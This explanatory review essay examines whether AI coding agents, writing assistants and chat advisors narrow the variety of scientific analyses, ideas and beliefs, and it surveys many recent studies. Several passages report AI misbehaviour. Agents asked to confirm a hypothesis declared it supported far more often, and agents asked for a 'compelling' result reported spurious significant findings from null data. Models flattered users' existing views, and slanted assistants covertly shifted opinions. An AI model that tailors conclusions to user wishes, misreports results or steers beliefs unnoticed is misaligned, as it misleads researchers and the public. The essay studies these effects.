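Bao and colleagues looked for similar tendencies in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. A program searched each abstract for null statements, sentences that predict or report the absence of an effect. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science had none. That share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards, especially in medicine, where more papers involve AI. Bao and colleagues also used embeddings to calculate each field's centre and its radius, the average distance of papers from the centre. Both centres moved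 faster after 2022. In medicine, the radius grew briefly and then shrank.

The timing fits the worry about AI, but the analysis doesn't identify which authors used a language model. Other things changed around the same time, such as the end of the surge in COVID-19 research, which could have shifted the centre of medicine by itself. Larger datasets also make non-significant results rarer. Bao and colleagues did rule out the possibility that null statements became rarer because language models polished the text. They had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the share of null statements stayed the same.

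Bao and colleagues also built a simulation to illustrate the harm such trends might do, and say that it isn't evidence. In it, AI produces more studies, but their errors are more alike and a larger share of null results stays hidden. Extra studies average away random errors but not shared ones, so knowledge peaks at an intermediate level of AI use. That level is lower in mature fields, which already have plenty of studies. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, including that 75% of null results stay hidden in human research and 85% under full automation. They didn't estimate those figures from their data.

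### One dataset and many analysts

The hundred laboratories could also use AI to analyse their results. In a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own (cited in Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*).

In a many-analyst study, many teams independently analyse the same data to answer the same question, which shows how much people's analyses differ. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as government help for the unemployed. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, because they chose different countries and years, measured immigration differently and used different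 statistical models.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed 20 runs with no memory of earlier ones. The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random. A specification is one full set of choices, from a list of 174, that produces one estimate. The similarity of two specifications is the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in either.

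| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Estimates not significantly different from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity within the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. This is true of the number of specifications, but Codex's specifications were much more alike than the human teams' were. It used ordinary least squares, the most basic kind of regression, in 95% of its runs. Both agents also varied less than the human teams in which countries they included, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement among those teams.

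Both agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most outcomes. But the agents' methods were more similar to each other (a median similarity of 0.55) than to those of the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). This suggests that analysts who switched to either agent would add some approaches that people rarely use and lose some that people do use. For example, a quarter of the human teams used a model that treats each country and year as a separate level, but only one Claude Code run and no Codex runs did.

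Counts like these depend on which choices the researchers thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that in another study of AI analysts, about a third of the choices researchers recovered fell outside the fixed list, including one that changed the conclusion. Both the agents and the human teams may therefore be more varied than the table suggests.

### Design and verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish between the design of an analysis, the choices that produce the estimates, and its verdict, the claim that those estimates do or don't support the hypothesis. Analysts with the same design and estimates can reach different verdicts. Suppose immigration has a negative estimated effect on support for all six social policies in an analysis, but the effect is statistically significant for only two. An analyst who had promised to declare the hypothesis supported only if four of the six effects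 were significant would say that the data don't support it, while one who had made no such promise could say that they do because all six effects were negative. Human analysts' estimates also don't fully determine their verdicts. In Breznau and colleagues' study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Alizadeh and colleagues varied the prompt to see how it affected the agents' methods, estimates and verdicts. In one version, they told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of the agents' methods but hardly affected their estimates, and the small changes in their verdicts could easily have been chance. In another version, they asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's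 share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could also be chance, but the share of its runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

Claude Code mostly did this by not stating a rule for reaching a verdict. Twelve of the 20 runs stated no rule, and at least ten of those declared support. With the neutral prompt, nine runs stated no rule, and only two of those declared support. Only three runs loosened a rule.

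Claude Code had more or less done what the prompt asked, and a human assistant with the same instructions might have done so too. Codex moved much less, from three supportive verdicts to five, but such prompts can affect it too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included some published findings that were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing, and the agents had to notice this. When the prompt encouraged confirmation, Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

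AI verdicts that follow the user's wishes could make a field look more varied than it is. If half the laboratories hoped to confirm hypothesis A and half hypothesis B, they might draw opposite verdicts from nearly identical estimates, without having gathered different evidence. If all of them hoped to confirm A, the same tendency to follow users' wishes would help them agree on it.

### Whether other studies agree

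In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already studied the referee question, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The AI analysts also disagreed widely, and on a question about television news, even their valid analyses found effects in opposite directions.

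Bertran and colleagues also found that telling an AI analyst a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, while asking it for confirmation had a large one. The share of supportive verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation. Unlike in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, the statistical results also changed, because the analysts searched for favourable specifications. An AI auditor rejected many of these runs, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Bertran and colleagues used older models, and their strongest prompt openly encouraged the search, so the two studies don't really conflict.

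The clearest evidence that AI analysts vary less than people comes from finance. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the market for a large American investment fund, following an earlier study with 164 human teams. The agents differed in some of the ways human analysts do. When asked how trading volume had changed, those that measured it in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. But all 150 fitted a trend line, and none calculated relative changes, as 58% of the human teams had. The wording of the instructions may have favoured trend lines.

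Gunsilius and colleagues gave more recent agents data from simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked them for one compelling and defensible finding. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. Someone who tested 18 unrelated outcomes and reported the best would find a significant result about 60% of the time, so the agents didn't need unusual methods. If a hundred laboratories used such an agent on their own data, they might report a hundred different findings, but that variety would come from chance patterns in the data rather than different ideas about the disease.

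### What each user sees

All these studies measure variety by running an agent many times, but a laboratory will usually run it once. Whether laboratories using the same model get different results depends first on how much that model varies between runs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the data analyses of six models differed between runs even with identical settings. But in Gao and Xiao's study, 87% of agents using the Claude Sonnet model tested market efficiency with one kind of measure, and 100% of those using Claude Opus chose another. If a hundred laboratories each ran Sonnet once, about 13 would probably choose a different measure from the majority, and if they all used Opus, perhaps none would. Similarly, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

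For hypotheses, differences between runs could be useful even if nobody compares the runs, because they could spread the laboratories across A and B. But if the advisor recommended B to 13 of the laboratories, those 13 would have to keep working on it long enough to test it. If every laboratory asked again each year and followed the new answer, about 13 would be working on B at any time, but the chance that a given laboratory had done so for five years in a row would be about 1 in 27,000. A scientist who trained on B and believes in it is much more likely to keep working on it.

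The benefit of varied analyses depends on somebody comparing the runs. When two teams reach opposite results from the same data, they learn that the answer depends on a choice they hadn't examined. A laboratory that sees only one run doesn't learn this, and may mistake a fragile result for a firm one. Claude Code tries about 53 specifications per run, which helps because one user sees many of the alternatives. However, if every user sees similar alternatives, the laboratories may differ from each other no more than if each had received a single analysis.

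Comparing runs can also destroy the variety among them before anyone has learned from it. When Gao and Xiao had their agents review one another's work, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using the less favoured kind of measure switched to the kind in those reports, and among agents using the same kind, the spread often fell by 80% or more. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes and attribute them to imitation.

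## Experiments on the diversity of ideas produced with AI

Nobody could overrule the AI agents in the finance study, but scientists can reject or change a model's suggestions. Premise 3, that similar answers make people's ideas more alike, therefore needs to be tested separately. Most experiments on this compare stories or product ideas that people produced with and without AI, though a recent one also compares hypotheses.

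### How to measure the variety of a set of ideas

Most experiments measure the collective diversity of a whole set of ideas by averaging the distance between the embeddings of every pair of texts in the set. Others have people group ideas that have the same meaning, then count the groups.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose the distance between two ideas is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The average distance is then the chance that two people picked at random have different ideas (the same person can be picked twice). The table shows both measures for the hundred laboratories.

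| What the laboratories pursue | Distinct hypotheses | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on A, 50 on B | 2 | 0.500 |
| 95 on A, 5 on B | 2 | 0.095 |
| 95 on A, 1 each on B, C, D, E and F | 6 | 0.097 |

The count is the same whether opinion is evenly split or nearly unanimous. The average distance hardly changes when four laboratories each take up a different new hypothesis, even though one of those hypotheses could be correct. Embeddings also reflect style, so two stories with different plots may seem alike because they share a tone.

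Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, compared the two kinds of measure. Three people independently sorted ten batches of 20 hypotheses into groups. An embedding measure ranked the batches much as they did (a correlation of 0.92), while a measure based on repeated pairs of words agreed with them far less (0.39). Embeddings therefore seem reasonably good at detecting large differences in the number of distinct hypotheses, but ten batches are too few to show that they detect small ones.

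### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

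Writers who could get five ideas from an AI produced stories that raters found 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and worth developing into a book. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of inventiveness beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. These changes are small, but the scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than other writers' stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

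Later work mostly agrees. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that using AI makes people's creative work more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than a random piece made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that a tendency to publish only positive results explained the effect.

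The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, contrasts suggesting ways to improve public transport with listing creative uses for a paperclip. This matters for science because a hypothesis also has to fit a defined problem. Dolan also reports a small effect in studies comparing published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, though few such studies exist.

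### What people change and what they keep

People in these experiments often had little reason to improve on the AI's first suggestion. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave participants a reason to do so. They had 200 people write a short story and 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Some competed for a bonus that went only to the most original work, while others earned a bonus by meeting a quality standard.

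Most people with the AI asked it for at least one complete draft. Those first drafts were 43% more similar to one another, on embedding measures, than the submitted versions, so editing and further requests restored much of the variety. In the story experiment, the difference in wording between people with and without AI nearly disappeared after editing, but a difference on the embedding measures remained, so wording was a poor guide to the remaining similarity. Part of that similarity may be stylistic, since the writers had outlined their stories before they could use the AI, and many AI drafts opened with the narrator waking up somewhere.

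The reward for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches people wrote alone. The stories also tended to be more varied with the reward, but this could have been chance. People who competed on originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. This is mildly encouraging for science, which rewards being first. However, people with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so practice alone may not restore the lost variety.

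### As more people use the same AI

An experiment that compares everyone using AI with nobody using it can't show what happens in between. Nguyen and colleagues derive this from the chance of picking different kinds of people. If a share x of a population uses the AI, two people picked at random are both non-users with probability (1−x)², both users with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1−x). The population's diversity is therefore

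(1−x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1−x) × M

where H is the average distance between two answers by non-users, A the distance between two answers by users, and M the distance between one of each.

H is 1 throughout the table. In the middle column, users copy the AI's answers. A is 0.33 there, the value Nguyen and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 on two hypothesis tasks, and M is assumed to be 1. The last column uses invented values for an AI whose answers vary nearly as much as people's (A = 0.9) and are unlike theirs (M = 1.1).

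| Share using the AI | Diversity with a repetitive AI | Diversity with a varied, unusual AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The group loses 4% of its diversity when the first quarter of the population adopts the repetitive AI, and 29% when the last quarter does. The diversity of ideas in a field could therefore change little while use is moderate and then fall quickly. With the varied AI, diversity peaks when only some people use it, because the group then has answers produced both with and without AI. Nguyen and colleagues found such peaks in several of their own tests.

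The researchers collected stories and hypotheses from online participants, with about 50 answers to each task in each condition. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People's explanations included a huge cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

The diversity of the answers depended on how people and the AI divided the work. Diversity collapsed when everyone copied a single model's answers. It fell less when people edited the AI's draft or the AI edited theirs. When the AI supplied only short ideas, which people could ask it to replace, and people wrote the answers themselves, their hypotheses were slightly more diverse than those of people without AI, and their stories were slightly less diverse.

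People who sorted the hypotheses into groups found the same pattern in a separate test. A batch of 20 contained an average of 7.5 distinct hypotheses when people worked alone, 7.7 when they wrote from AI ideas, and 1.8 when GPT-5.4 did everything. The extra variety in the first experiment is too small to mean much, but these results show no sign that writing from AI ideas reduced variety.

Surprisingly, diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answers than when the roles were reversed. An idea of a few words leaves the mechanism to the writer, and a single model may produce similar mechanisms each time. A laboratory that has its own hunch and asks an AI to develop it into a full hypothesis could therefore lose some originality.

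Nguyen and colleagues also tried a more varied agent, which drew on five models and answered as different characters, such as a fan of crime novels. When people copied the agent's hypotheses, diversity was higher than with the single model, and the difference equaled 44% of the diversity of people working alone. Slightly more than half of this gain came from the characters and the rest from mixing models. When people used AI ideas to write their own hypotheses, the varied agent made almost no difference.

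In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues simulated each level of use by mixing answers from people with and without the AI. In practice, people choose whether to use the AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't. When the researchers let new participants choose, between half and two-thirds used the AI, and the diversity of the hypotheses was within three percentage points of the prediction in all three conditions.

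### Groups that became more varied

Seeing many ideas from ChatGPT made people's own ideas more varied in an experiment reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). More than 800 volunteers suggested creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre, after seeing examples from earlier participants in the same condition and, in some conditions, from ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the variety also grew faster as the experiment went on, but individual ideas were no more original. A few ChatGPT examples made no difference.

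This may not conflict with the other findings. Participants without AI saw only what recent participants had written, so each group was reusing its own ideas, while ChatGPT added ideas from outside the group. People also saw the examples without asking for them or having to build on them. A field that has discussed the same two hypotheses for years might benefit similarly, provided the AI suggests something the field hasn't considered.

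Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, followed stories through 25 rounds of rewriting by 879 people and GPT-4o, in networks of people only, AI only, or both. Each network had 25 positions, and in every round the person or AI at each position picked a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. All the stories began with a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

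The AI-only network began with the most varied stories, but they gradually became less varied as they drifted toward dreams and outer space. People mostly kept John, the cat and the keys from the original story. The mixed network started with about as much variety as the human-only network, gained the most, and ended as the most diverse of the three. Shiiku and colleagues attribute this to the combination of people, who preserved parts of the original, and AI, which introduced new material.

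Judging from the number of stories, the experiment appears to have used only one network of each kind, so a chance development in one network could explain part of the difference. The measure was also based on shared words, so a story that replaces John with a celestial traveller scores as different even if the plot is the same. On average, raters found the mixed network's stories no more creative than those of people alone.

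### After people stop using the AI

If people's ideas stay similar after they stop using an AI, a field can't restore its diversity just by taking the AI away. Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that removing a suggestion from the screen doesn't necessarily remove it from the user's thinking.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 61 students. For five days, half of them used ChatGPT to think of uses for objects and solve product-design problems, while the others did the same tasks alone. The ChatGPT group did better during those days but lost the advantage once they had to work without it.

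However, their answers remained more alike than the other group's. A month later, when everyone thought of uses for a sponge without AI, the average similarity was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the other group. The two groups had been almost equal on the first day, at 0.35 and 0.36. The sponge task was new, so the students can't have been repeating ChatGPT's answers to it. They may have picked up a way of approaching such tasks.

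That effect would be important, but this is weak evidence for it. The similarity of the control group's answers varied between 0.30 and 0.48 from day to day, far more than the gap after a month. Jo and Raghavan also warn that similarity scores within a group depend on one another, so ordinary statistical tests overstate the certainty of such results. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of persistence in the few studies that looked for it, but consider the evidence preliminary.

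### Whether stories can stand in for hypotheses

Readers who want a choice of stories lose something whenever stories become more alike, but a scientific field loses only if better hypotheses go untested as a result. Suppose that, without AI, 40 of the hundred laboratories would pursue A and the other 60 would be spread over 30 far-fetched hypotheses. After they consult a model, 70 pursue A and 30 pursue B, a correct hypothesis that nobody had thought of. The chance that two randomly chosen laboratories pursue different hypotheses falls from 83% to 42%, but the field is now much more likely to find the cause.

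A set of ideas can also become more varied without becoming more useful. Nguyen and colleagues asked for hypotheses that would strike people as novel and surprising. One answer proposed that students at a school sing in the hallways because the school stands on the site of a music academy whose acoustics make them want to sing. This hypothesis adds diversity, but few people would fund a study of it. Raters judged whether the hypotheses were usable and creative, but nobody tested whether any were true.

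As in the landscape models, variety helps more on rugged problems than on smooth ones, according to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026).

Unlike scientists, most participants also had no special knowledge of the subject, so they had few ideas of their own to weigh against the AI's. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the ratings of the most inventive writers' stories hardly changed with AI, but that doesn't show whether the stories stayed as varied. Specialists might resist a model's suggestions better than online volunteers, or they might all accept the same suggestion because they can see that it is plausible.

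For hypotheses, a better measure than average distance would be the number of plausible ones with enough laboratories working on them for a fair test. By that measure, a promising hypothesis dropping from two laboratories to none matters far more than A dropping from 70 to 60. The participants in these experiments submitted ideas but didn't go on to work on them, so we can't tell from the results how many hypotheses would have kept enough laboratories.

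## Whether people who consult the same model come to agree

Researchers can work on hypothesis A without believing it, so evidence that AI makes people's stories or hypotheses more alike doesn't show that it makes their beliefs more alike. Beliefs still matter to the field, because a researcher who thinks hypothesis B is correct will probably return to it when money and time allow. Most of the experiments used to argue that premise 3 holds for beliefs show that AI can shift the average opinion. A group's average can move a long way while its members disagree as much as before, so these experiments don't show that a million people who hear the same opinion from the same model would come to share it, though that is plausible.

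### The average and the spread

Let b be a person's belief, such as their confidence that hypothesis A is correct, and let a be the advisor's view. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards the advisor, each person's new belief is

(1 − w)b + wa

The average belief moves a fraction w of the way towards a. The term wa is the same for everyone, so the difference between any two people shrinks to (1 − w) times what it was. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shrinks to (1 − w)² times what it was. With w = 0.3, about half of the variance remains (0.7² = 0.49).

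Real advisors may adjust their answers to the user, which is called sycophancy. Suppose the advisor moves its answer a fraction s of the way from its own view towards the user's. The formula stays the same, except that w(1 − s) replaces w. If s is 1, the advisor repeats each person's opinion, so it neither shrinks the spread nor corrects anyone's mistake. If s is above 1, the advisor exaggerates what each user already thinks and people move apart.

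The table applies this to the hundred laboratories, assuming that w is 0.3, that the leaders' confidence in A is spread evenly from 20% to 80%, and that each leader favours whichever hypothesis they think is more likely.

| The advisor's confidence in A | Average afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Laboratories favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 50% | 17.3 points | 50 |
| 50% to everyone | 50% | 12.1 points | 50 |
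| 70% to everyone | 56% | 12.1 points | 64 |
| 90% to everyone | 62% | 12.1 points | 79 |
| 70%, moved halfway to the user's view | 53% | 14.7 points | 56 |
| The user's own view | 50% | 17.3 points | 50 |

If an advisor gives every laboratory an estimate of 50%, their beliefs become much more alike, but no laboratory changes which hypothesis it favours. An estimate of 90% reduces the spread of beliefs by exactly the same amount, but leads 29 laboratories to favour the other hypothesis. The shift in the average belief can therefore matter more for premature convergence than the reduction in spread.

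The formula also assumes that everyone gives the advisor the same weight. Suppose all hundred leaders are 40% confident in A, the advisor's estimate is 90%, and only half of the leaders take it into account. If those fifty use w = 0.3, they rise to 55% and the others stay at 40%, so the group no longer agrees.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a rough idea of how much weight people give to an AI's answer. Participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Suppose 60 out of 100 people answer "sad", the other 40 answer "happy", and the AI answers "happy". At that rate, about 20 of the 60 would switch, and the group would be split 60 to 40 for "happy", as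 divided as before.

This influence may not depend on special trust in machines. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people responded similarly to the same advice whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. If so, a shared AI advisor would differ from a human one mainly in how many people it reaches.

### Writing assistants that take a side

The best-known evidence that AI changes opinions is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social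 media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.22 standard deviations, and the negative assistant produced a similar shift in the other direction.

Jakesch and colleagues report only the change in the average opinion, but their figures suggest that the spread hardly changed. If "good" counts as 1, "undecided" as 0 and "not good" as −1, the variance was 0.68 among people who wrote alone and, estimated from the size of the shift, roughly 0.66 among those with the positive assistant. The two assistants also pushed their users apart, so a society that used both would end up with more disagreement, and slanted assistants make opinions converge only if they are slanted the same way.

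Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with it, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 30% said they weren't.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two similar experiments that some of the same researchers ran later. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the view in its suggestions than the opinions of people who didn't. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and it was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance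 and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the view in the assistant's suggestions, and warning them about its bias made no difference.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The results in both news accounts are averages, so they support only the weaker claim that a biased assistant can pull many people in the same direction. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. An article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘霞, 2026), describes the change as still present weeks later, but Dolan reports that the experiments measured only short-term effects. The newspaper may have mistaken the gap before the writing task for one after it.

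People can encounter slanted text without asking for advice. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries above search results also shifted readers' average attitude towards the summary's position on four public issues, compared with a group that saw no summary.

### Conversations with ordinary models

In these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's position, whereas a typical chatbot isn't told to take a side on the death penalty. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six widely used models without such instructions, and it did measure the spread of opinion. In the study, 4,088 people in the United States rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals covered taxes, climate, voting and the regulation of chatbots. A control group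 talked to the model about travel.

People's ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots, but the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 and 0.10 points respectively. The difference from the control group could have been chance (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence that AI increases disagreement. It is better evidence that a single conversation doesn't reduce disagreement much.

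The six models affected people's views in much the same way, even though users rated some as far more accurate or enjoyable than others, so Premise 2 seems to have held here. This makes it more surprising that people's opinions did not become more alike.

Conversation with other people had the opposite effect. Hewitt and colleagues took their proposals from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. In those polls, the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31. After conversations with AI, the party gap was essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a citizen from the other party is less likely to do, but they didn't test this.

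### When the advisor agrees with the user

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by varying how sycophantic the AI was. Each of 1,510 people completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the decision with an OpenAI model for about three minutes beforehand. In some conversations, the model had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

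The ordinary model was already sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. The extra instructions raised that share to 77%. The ordinary model still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, from a starting gap of about 1.03. The more sycophantic model had no clear effect in either direction. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would widen the gap.

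The ordinary model closed 21% of the gap, so w(1 − s) in the formula was about 0.21. If everyone had moved by that fraction towards a common view, about 62% of the variance would have remained. With the more sycophantic model, about 94% would have remained. These variance figures are only illustrations, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between two group averages, and people within each group could have become more varied at the same time.

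That may partly explain why Hewitt and colleagues found no convergence, since they measured the spread of all opinions together. The tasks also differed. Few people start with a settled view on an unfamiliar tax calculation, but many have had one for years on fossil fuels or free college tuition. Choosing between hypotheses A and B is probably more like the tax calculation for a new doctoral student, and more like the political question for a professor who has worked on B for two decades.

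Some of the convergence was an improvement. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary model made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, so they can still learn from the AI. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

Sycophancy might still increase, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend since 2024 among the 102 other models they tested. There was also no sign that users wanted more of it, as participants found the more sycophantic model slightly less useful. In the case of the hundred laboratories, a less sycophantic advisor would correct more individual mistakes but also remove more of the differences between laboratories.

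### Persuasion that lasts, and groups that find agreement

A short experiment could overstate the effect of AI on beliefs if people soon drift back to their old opinions. It could also understate the effect, because people consult models repeatedly. If each person moved 30% of the way towards the same view on five occasions, the variance in their opinions would fall to about 3% of its original value. But a person who hears the same argument a fifth time has little reason to be moved by it again, so the real effect of repetition is probably much smaller.

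Some changes in belief last. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The study measured average belief among believers and did not measure how widely views varied across the public. If people who never believed the theory did not change their views, the public's views would have become more alike, but losing disagreement about a false conspiracy theory does not harm inquiry.

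An AI that argues with people may also do more to bring their views closer together than one that supports them. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared debating a chatbot with writing an essay alone. Opinion polarization fell 0.43 standard deviations more among people who argued for their own view against the chatbot than among the essay writers. Other participants had to argue against their own view while the chatbot eloquently defended it, which seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering.

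However, people can become less polarized without agreeing more about the issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that claimed to belong to one party but sometimes took the position typical of the other. Participants came to feel less hostile towards their opponents, or less attached to their own side, without changing their positions much. A field would benefit if something similar happened between supporters of A and B, because they might read each other's papers while still testing different hypotheses.

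People can also use AI deliberately to help a group reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups in the United Kingdom write their opinions on political questions. An AI model drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it in response to members' criticisms. The researchers found that members' positions moved closer together.

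The model built each statement from the opinions of one group's members, so different groups could agree on different positions. A mediator of this kind could help the members of one laboratory agree on a plan without drawing other laboratories towards it. If a whole field used it to write a consensus statement on the cause of the disease, however, it could draw those laboratories towards the same view.

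### Whether models standardize thought

Sourati and colleagues make the broadest case that AI homogenizes belief. In a 2026 opinion piece in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, they argue that language models are standardizing how people write, what perspectives they take and how they reason. On perspectives, they draw on research showing that people who recall events together come to remember and forget the same details. A model that makes the same suggestions to millions of people could have a similar effect on a far larger scale.

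Sourati also suggests that homogenization could reach people who don't use AI. He says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because it would seem more credible. In a scientific field, that pressure might come from reviewers who were all used to framing a problem in one way.

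The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Sourati and colleagues rely mainly on the experiment with slanted writing assistants for evidence of changes in what people believe, and that experiment measured a shift in average belief. Much of their evidence on reasoning concerns how models reason, not how their users do. They acknowledge that nobody has followed users for long enough to learn the long-term effects. Chat records don't provide this evidence because they show what people discuss, not what they conclude.

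According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Sourati's later analysis of more than 880,000 texts found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Burtch found a similar pattern on Kaggle, where programmers' code became more uniform but their methods did not.

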